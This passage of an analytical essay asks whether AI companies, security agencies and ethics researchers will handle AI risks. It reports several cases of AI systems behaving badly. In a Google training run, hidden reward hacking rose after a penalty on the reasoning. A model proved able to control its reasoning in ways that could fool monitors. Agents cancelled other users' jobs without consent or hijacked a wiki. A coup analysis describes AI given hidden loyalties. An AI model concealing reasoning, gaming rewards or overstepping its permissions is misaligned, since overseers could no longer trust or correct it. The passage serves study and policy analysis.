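|---|---|---|---|---|
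| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

The first row is more interesting than the difference between 4% and 6%. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. Customers notice an invented fact or a broken program, while misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. We would expect this pattern if the 2022 objection were right. But the numbers are small, and keywords are a crude guide. Strauss and colleagues classed only 18% of the finance papers as safety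 research, so most of them presumably just apply AI to finance.

Neither study can show whether companies do alignment research because it pays. All three companies in the 2024 count had reducing large-scale AI risk among their founding aims, and Delaney and colleagues deliberately left such values out of their analysis. They noted that Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, perhaps because of its own history rather than an industry-wide incentive. Strauss and colleagues, who are critical of this influence, also trace the companies' focus on alignment partly to worries about existential risk. So some of the "others" expected to handle easy-alignment worlds are AI safety people who took jobs at AI companies. Their work still counts as coverage, but it may be less likely than profitable work to survive a change of management.

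### When training hides the problem

Google has since published a small but direct example of training that removed the signs of a fault and left the fault in place. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for evidence of reward hacking, which means getting a good score in training without doing the task properly. For instance, a coding model might rewrite the tests when it was supposed to fix the program. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning.

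*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that usually go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair measure of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones had gone from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was responsible for the drop.

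The run shows that the mechanism proposed in 2022 is real and that a company can trigger it by accident, but it was small and not part of any model Google sells, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. However, Google's own staff found and published the effect, and Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Once someone has measured a hidden fault, the company has good reason to act, because it relies on readable reasoning to supervise its models.

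But somebody has to think of the measurement first. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide things from a monitor. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Teams of agents

Delaney and colleagues expected companies' incentive to study multi-agent failures to stay weak, so these failures are a good test of what companies do by default. Hung and colleagues found that federal AI documents hardly mention the subject. Two sets of experiments from 2026 show how multi-agent systems can fail.

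Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

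No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the $100,000 budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which cost $108,000. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

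Greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers therefore can't predict how a team will behave on one task by testing a model alone or a team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient data and notice that it was missing cases, and less likely to repair it when they did notice. The single agent's advantage, averaged over the models, was 24 points. Adjusting statistically for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to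 fix it reduced the advantage to 4 points. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it is a statistical adjustment and relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. The same behaviours explained much less in the recommender task.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to write a document setting out the safety requirements for everyone. That brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. The single agent may be a poor standard for a hospital with a fixed budget, because it saved more patients by overspending more. But few hospitals would want the number of agents that wrote the program to determine whether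 it overspends to save more patients.

All nine agents in those teams worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user and made the users share something scarce. They ran 77 scenarios with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, and compared the teams with a single coordinating agent that served every user.

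| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of work done, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of code merged, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

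These figures are for Claude Opus 5. In a fourth setting, where agents filled a joint food order or booked a trip, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The failures had different causes. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the food orders, one agent often paid before reading the message containing the request.

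The remedies worked, but each suited only its own setting. For the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information that reached it through other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3%, better than the coordinator's 84.3%. For the food orders, they blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed orders with Opus 5, 73.1% succeeded with the block, compared with 45.5% without it.

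Someone has to have the authority to impose such rules. A company that sells a team of nine AI programmers can name a safety lead before shipping the team. But when agents from four companies, acting for sixteen strangers, meet in the same booking system, nobody has that authority unless the system's operator takes it on.

Anthropic paid for some of this work through its Fellows Program, which supported both studies. The researchers came from Harvard, Stanford, the Constellation Institute and Anthropic, and one was independent. Anthropic also published a page on the problems of multi-agent systems in August 2026. So the forecast that companies would neglect the subject looks too pessimistic for at least one of them, probably because agents have become a product. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would write over 20% of the public code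 changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

Universities also contribute without company money. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), working at the University of Tokyo, had 50 AI agents choose between two roads. When they added a one-sentence warning to a traffic tip, saying that others might follow it too, most of the agents crowded onto the same road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, though any one agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Such an experiment requires access to a model but no inside knowledge from the company that made it.

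### The five tests

The companies do very differently on the three kinds of problem that an easy-alignment world might contain.

| Test | Getting a model to do as intended | Failures among many agents | Misuse, automation and shifts of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes, most of their safety papers | Growing since 2024 | Some on misuse, little on the rest |
| Mandate | Yes, for their own models | Only for their own products | Only for their own products |
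| Means | Yes | Yes for one company's team, no for strangers' agents | Partly |
| Incentive | Strong if customers notice the fault | Strong inside a product, weak between products | Weak if the harm falls on outsiders |
| Foresight | Partly | Little so far | A stated intention |

AI companies own the strongest models, the records of how people use them and the computers to run experiments. One pass of an Opus 5 team through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Paliskara and colleagues note that most researchers can't yet afford such work. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to usage records, with some legal protection, since the records may reveal harms for which a company could be liable. These resources don't equip companies to handle mass unemployment, which would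 take taxes, benefits and labor law.

Companies have less incentive to work on safety, even for their own models, than the number of safety papers suggests. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company gains from tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Companies may also delay disclosing bad news. Paliskara and colleagues cite press reports from September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, and that this had stayed secret for weeks. Such delays undermine the 2022 hope that small disasters would make the danger obvious, because people can't learn from disasters they haven't heard about. Rivalry between companies adds to the problem unless they agree on common limits.

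Foresight is hardest to judge from outside. Google's safety report has a section on whether models recognise tests and deliberately underperform, a problem few customers would complain about. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that it should keep assuming it could be in one of the worst until there is enough evidence that it isn't. Its plans for a world where alignment proves easy were much vaguer. It said it "may also pivot" to helping policymakers with the structural risks of advanced AI, which it expected to be among the largest remaining dangers.

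## Security agencies and the misuse of AI

An AI company can refuse to help a hacker and close the hacker's account, but it can't search a house, guard a hospital's computers or deter a foreign army. If misuse is the main danger from AI, dealing with it therefore looks like a job for security agencies, which have legal powers, secret information and long experience of people who mean harm. But most of that experience is with outsiders, and US federal AI documents have the same slant, with plenty on weapons and cyberattacks and almost nothing on concentrated power. So the agencies may cover misuse by criminals well but do badly when their own governments are the ones misusing AI.

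### Breaking into Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the science ministry, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. To test hacking, it builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network in which AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest one.

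Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, helped review the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network has separate account systems for the office, management and research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the computers run protective software and sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and this time nobody deliberately included a way in for attackers.

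Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. Its task was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section, which would give the model control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
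| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only in July. The two newer models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments on them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It had spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

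Several conditions favored the models:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking.
- No security team was watching for intruders, so the models never had to hide or cope with someone throwing them out.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest patches.
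- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router mistake matters most because it weakens the evidence that these models can get a foothold in a well-defended network. The test is still good evidence that they can take over such a network once they have a foothold. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in its next version. Real attackers, though, often get a foothold by tricking an employee, which the models couldn't do because Zero Energy had no employees. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human expert steering the model could improve them.

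OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its scale. It gives this rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy supports the rating on the second criterion. This makes the safeguards important, and they have improved. In OpenAI's tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on monitoring and stricter limits for suspicious accounts to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

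### Patches that nobody installs

Most attackers don't have an Astra model with its safeguards off, and so far they haven't needed one. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software written for authorised security testing, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Closing those weaknesses would help against all of these attacks, including the ones run on other developers' open models, which OpenAI's refusals do nothing to prevent.

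AI also helps to fix security flaws. In August more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories were hopeful about what they called the "defenders' window", in which AI could repair weaknesses that had built up for years. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he still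 expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because organisations had tolerated known weaknesses for too long.

A patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other care trusts in England, and that the infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures. AI shortens the time between a patch's release and the first attack on machines that lack it, but a hospital still has to check that the update won't break a scanner and find a night when it can switch the scanner off.

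Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made the related argument in September that AI may help attackers more than defenders because defenders can't yet give it as much freedom (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses nothing if their AI agent crashes a stranger's server. If a hospital's own agent crashes the server that holds the drug records, patients may be harmed and somebody will lose their job. Better models should reduce this disadvantage by making fewer mistakes, but they won't remove it while defenders have to answer for the ones that remain.

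Security agencies can advise hospitals, but they mostly can't do the work for them. The NCSC is not a regulator and can't order a company to replace an old server. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, blamed "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment. The money would have to come from the hospitals, utilities and firms, or from the ministries that fund them.

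The closest American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lost nearly a third of its staff in 2025, the year before AI-assisted attacks began to rise. It shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400. The United States has some 50,000 community water systems, many of them run by small towns. That is about twenty for each remaining CISA employee, and hospitals need the agency's help too. The cuts were a political decision that a later government could reverse, but replacing the lost experience would take years.

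The agencies clearly give AI-enabled cyberattacks enough attention. They also have a clear mandate to investigate attackers and warn potential victims, but much less power to make those victims spend money on security. Their resources are excellent for measurement but limited for defence. Incentives are weak where they matter most, because a small firm that skimps on security passes part of the damage to its customers and suppliers. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* contains projections to 2028, which is more foresight than most communities have shown. But AISI has repeatedly had to revise its own forecasts upwards this year, and its hardest cyber range was beaten the first time anyone used it. Cyberattack is the best-covered kind of AI misuse, but coverage is still poor for small hospitals and town waterworks.

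### The request to pause codebreaking

Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and most private messages. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that no ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics. Organisations are slowly switching to these methods.

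In 2026 AI began to find weaknesses as well. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither threatened any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on the blog of the programmer Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already choosing new methods and could now test them harder before relying on them.

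The companies kept their next findings private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks other countries' codes, then asked the companies to pause the work. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

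On 2 December the government went public with two notices that were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA, in its own notice, wrote of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint notice from three federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be accurate if the attack is real but still takes too many resources to carry out, though neither notice gives enough detail to tell.

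The two companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had also moved up the switch to post-quantum methods in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed to one.

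To defend their research, they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who had published an article the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued that people come to trust a cipher because experts have tried and failed to break it, so testing makes cryptography stronger. She also argued that slowing down legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think that current encryption was failing, but wanted organisations to build systems that let them quickly replace one method with another. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells cryptographic technology, which is relevant to her argument but doesn't make it wrong.

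The attack on HAWK is good evidence for Goldwasser's view. A pause on all such research in the spring would have left the weakness in place, and some organisations might have adopted the method before anyone noticed. But HAWK was only a candidate, so finding a flaw in it hurt nobody. If thieves got hold of an attack on a method that billions of people already use, they could use it at once, and could also read old messages if they had recorded the encrypted traffic. A pause limited to research on methods in current use would keep most of the benefits that Goldwasser describes.

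Such a pause would be more useful the further behind the adversaries are. Waiting gains little if a rival will find the same weakness within three months, but if the rival would need two years, the pause could cover most of the time that slower organisations need to switch. The two companies expect to finish switching by mid-2027, but they employ some of the world's best engineers. A hospital whose infusion pumps have encryption built into the hardware may need much longer. An intelligence agency can estimate rivals' progress and outsiders can't, so the NSA may have had good reasons for its request but been unable to publish them.

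In this case the NSA noticed the danger early, had the expertise to understand it and acted within months, so "others" did handle something that the AI safety community could not have handled alone. VandeHei calls the agency the only federal one able to test top models in this way. Its incentives are less reassuring, because it gains from weaknesses that only it knows about. The NSA had found the flaw behind WannaCry and kept it for its own operations until somebody stole and published it. An agency that oversees a small secret team of codebreakers might well want to fix what the team finds, but it might also want to use it first.

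### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, so agencies should have fewer mixed motives about biological weapons. The fear is that AI will give people without training the skills to make these weapons. Testing models on written questions can't settle whether it will, because laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge. Hong and colleagues tested this with people in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026.

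Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had registered their measures in advance, and the main one was how many people completed the core set of tasks.

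| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, which spans everything from a moderate hindrance to a very large help.

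The result is reassuring about untrained people using the AI of summer 2025, because about 95% of them failed with or without it. It is much weaker evidence of how much AI helped, because with four successes in one group and five in the other, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models tested are also about a year and a half old now. In hacking, AI went in eight months from completing a small, weakly defended network for the first time to solving a hardened one in every run. Laboratory skill may improve more slowly, since a model can't do the physical work, but a trial of models that have since been replaced can't establish the present risk. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may need help with something else.

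Repeating the trial would be fairly simple. It requires a laboratory, a few months and people willing to learn, and governments could pay for a new trial with every major generation of models. But if a trial takes three months to run and six to analyse and publish, companies will usually have improved on the models it tested by the time the results appear.

### Rules for ordering DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus has to get its genetic material, usually by ordering it from a company that makes DNA. To screen these orders, the company compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether a customer who orders a match has a legitimate use for it. Unlike safeguards inside AI models, screening works regardless of which model the customer consulted, or whether they consulted one at all.

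The rules were patchy at the start of 2026. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind companies that sold to everyone else. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by the end of the year. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 backed screening for federally funded institutions, and in early 2026 senators from both parties introduced a bill that would extend screening to sellers in general.

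The British government published voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty as part of a Biotech Act, but the proposal still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. So at that point none of the three had a law in force that required every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders.

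Voluntary screening has serious gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it in 2023 by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies sent them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and many of the companies did screen their orders. A company that screens carefully has higher costs and slower deliveries than one that doesn't. Requiring all sellers to screen would remove that disadvantage, which is presumably why some of the larger sellers have asked for such a rule.

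AI also makes screening harder. A team led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI could redesign known toxins with sequences different enough from the originals to evade screening software. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and after they patched it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A company and a few academics foresaw this problem, and security agencies played only a small part.

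Responsibility for preventing biological misuse is spread much more widely than responsibility for hacking. The FBI investigates suspicious orders in the United States, but science offices, health departments and trade ministries write the rules, and sellers screen the orders. Almost all of them have paid attention to the risk and have the technical means to reduce it, but at the start of 2026 they had no general duty to use those means. This is one of the few gaps that a fairly short law could mostly close, and such a law has support from across politics. The argument that others will eventually act is therefore more believable here than elsewhere, though it would help more if they acted before AI models improve much further.

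### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Agencies that hunt for hackers and terrorists look for outside threats, but *AI-enabled coups*, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for Forethought in 2025, is about people inside the government or the AI companies. The paper starts from the fact that plotters need other people's help, a need that has helped defeat coups before. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the coup collapsed partly because an elite unit would not storm the parliament building. Plotters would not face such a refusal from a force of AI systems that follows orders.

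The plotters don't need to automate an entire army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed in their barracks, so it might be enough to control a small automated force and confuse everybody else for a few days. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could get into this position:

- A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. The systems follow the leader's orders even when the orders are illegal.
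- Someone with access to the training process gives AI systems a hidden loyalty. The army tests and buys them without noticing, and they act on it later.
- A few people have sole access to the strongest AI. They use it to plan, to persuade or to hack, and nobody with comparable AI is in a position to resist.

The remedies follow from the causes. Companies and governments can agree that AI systems must not help anyone seize power, including the people who own or command them. Independent auditors can check the systems for hidden loyalties, though this requires very good security during training and better methods than exist today. Several institutions can have access to the best models, so that no single office has a monopoly on them.

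The argument relies on AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials. AI will probably reach that point in drone warfare and surveillance before it does in infantry and tax offices. The argument also relies on the transition happening faster than the law can adapt. If the transition were slow, parliaments could limit military AI before armies depended on it, but a patient leader would also have time to replace reluctant officials one ministry at a time, each time citing plausible reasons of efficiency. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the case rests on reasoning and history, and people who trust constitutional safeguards more will rate the danger lower. However, the remedies are a small burden compared with the damage a coup would do, and most would also help against ordinary sabotage.

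### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it is to agree on even the first remedy. Anthropic, which had been supplying its model Claude to the US military, wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon refused these restrictions and insisted on using the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not drop its conditions, the government designated the company a "supply-chain risk" under laws written mainly to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive systems.

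The government had serious reasons. Elected leaders and the officers under them, unlike a private company, are accountable for how the country fights. Officials said they had no wish to conduct illegal surveillance and that the military already had rules about human control of weapons, so they saw the extra terms as giving a supplier a veto over lawful decisions. A commander also can't rely on a system that might refuse in the middle of an operation because its maker disapproves. The government also argued that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

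Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and that "lawful" offers less protection than it seems. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Going through millions of these records used to take more analysts than any agency had. AI can do it cheaply, so buying them may become a means of mass surveillance without any change in the law.

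The courts reached different results under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted that the company's influence over its models could be a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

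Davidson and colleagues' argument partly supports the government. A company that can quietly change how military AI behaves is well placed to give it a hidden loyalty, and heads of AI companies are among the plotters they worry about. But the company can use the same influence to make the AI refuse an illegal order, which is the remedy they recommend against a president. A published list of what the AI must refuse, approved by Congress and tested by outside auditors, would meet both concerns better than either side's position, because neither the company nor the president could change it secretly.

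A company's refusal is a fragile safeguard because the government can turn to another company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost as soon as the talks with Anthropic failed, and said its contract reflected the same two principles. If a government were determined to break such clauses, their strength would depend on who would find out about the breach.

### Who could find out

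Judges could rule on the designations because the government issued them openly and against a company that could afford to sue. Courts can check an agency only when someone outside it has enough evidence to start a case, and people under secret surveillance usually don't know they're being watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an NSA surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't show that the agency was intercepting their messages. Edward Snowden's leaks began a few months later.

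The NSA's new role in AI raises the same difficulty. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he regards the handling of the encryption findings as smart. Secrecy is easy to defend for an unpublished attack on the world's encryption, but harder to defend for the reviews as a whole, because outsiders can't tell whether the agency holds back a model for being dangerous or for refusing something the government wants.

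Congress's intelligence committees can question security agencies, and departments have inspectors general, who investigate them from within and have access to secret files. President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors general. A president who can remove inspectors general faces few checks inside the executive branch, and members of the president's party in Congress may not want to impose any.

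When the state itself misuses AI, the agencies' strengths add to the danger. They understand surveillance and automated weapons better than anyone, and they have the means to use both. Their mandate is to protect the government, and it seldom covers threats that the government itself poses. An official who investigates a possible coup by the head of state risks dismissal if the suspicion is wrong and perhaps worse if it is right. More time and larger budgets would make the agencies better at stopping hackers but would not change their mandate or the risks to their officials. Safety researchers who leave hacking to the agencies are at least relying on institutions that want to stop it. Audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties, and rules on which orders a military AI must refuse, need sponsors whom the people under suspicion can't dismiss.

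## AI ethics researchers and harms from deployed systems

In a slow world, much of the harm may come from AI that companies and public bodies use openly and legally. A bank's model turns down good borrowers from poor districts, a welfare office stops a family's payments because of a score nobody can explain, and a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. AI ethics researchers look for this kind of harm, which security agencies don't, and they were studying it well before ChatGPT came out.

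### What the two fields study

Suppose an employer uses AI to sort job applications. An ethics researcher will probably ask whether the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men, whether rejected applicants can find out why and appeal, and whether the employer should use such a system at all. A safety researcher is more likely to ask whether the system does what its developers intended, whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and what a much stronger version might do. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as a problem of justice.

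Safety and ethics researchers also use different methods. Safety researchers attack models in the laboratory, examine their inner workings and run small experiments on failures they expect from later systems. Ethics researchers audit products already in use, interview the people affected by them, and draw on law, history and sociology. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for telling men from women in photographs. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released new versions with a much smaller gap between the two groups. This is coverage in the sense used here, because two outsiders found a fault and got it reduced.

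The two groups quarrelled in public in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Some of the angriest criticism came from people who also worked on AI's harms to society, who objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored damage the industry was already doing. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that the resulting picture of two hostile camps is mostly wrong, because opinions vary far more widely and both sides have a good deal of goodwill.

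### How separate the fields are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "racial bias"). They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 as mixed. They labeled each author by the combined scores of that author's papers. The keywords are a rough guide. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on testing a hiring tool for racial bias could count as mixed.

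Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But this figure appears to exclude collaborations involving the 51% of these authors who had a mixed record, so it describes the more specialised half.

The paper's other main result is weaker. Roytburg and Miller write in the abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. Of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, 88.1% pass through the 5% of authors with the most co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors.

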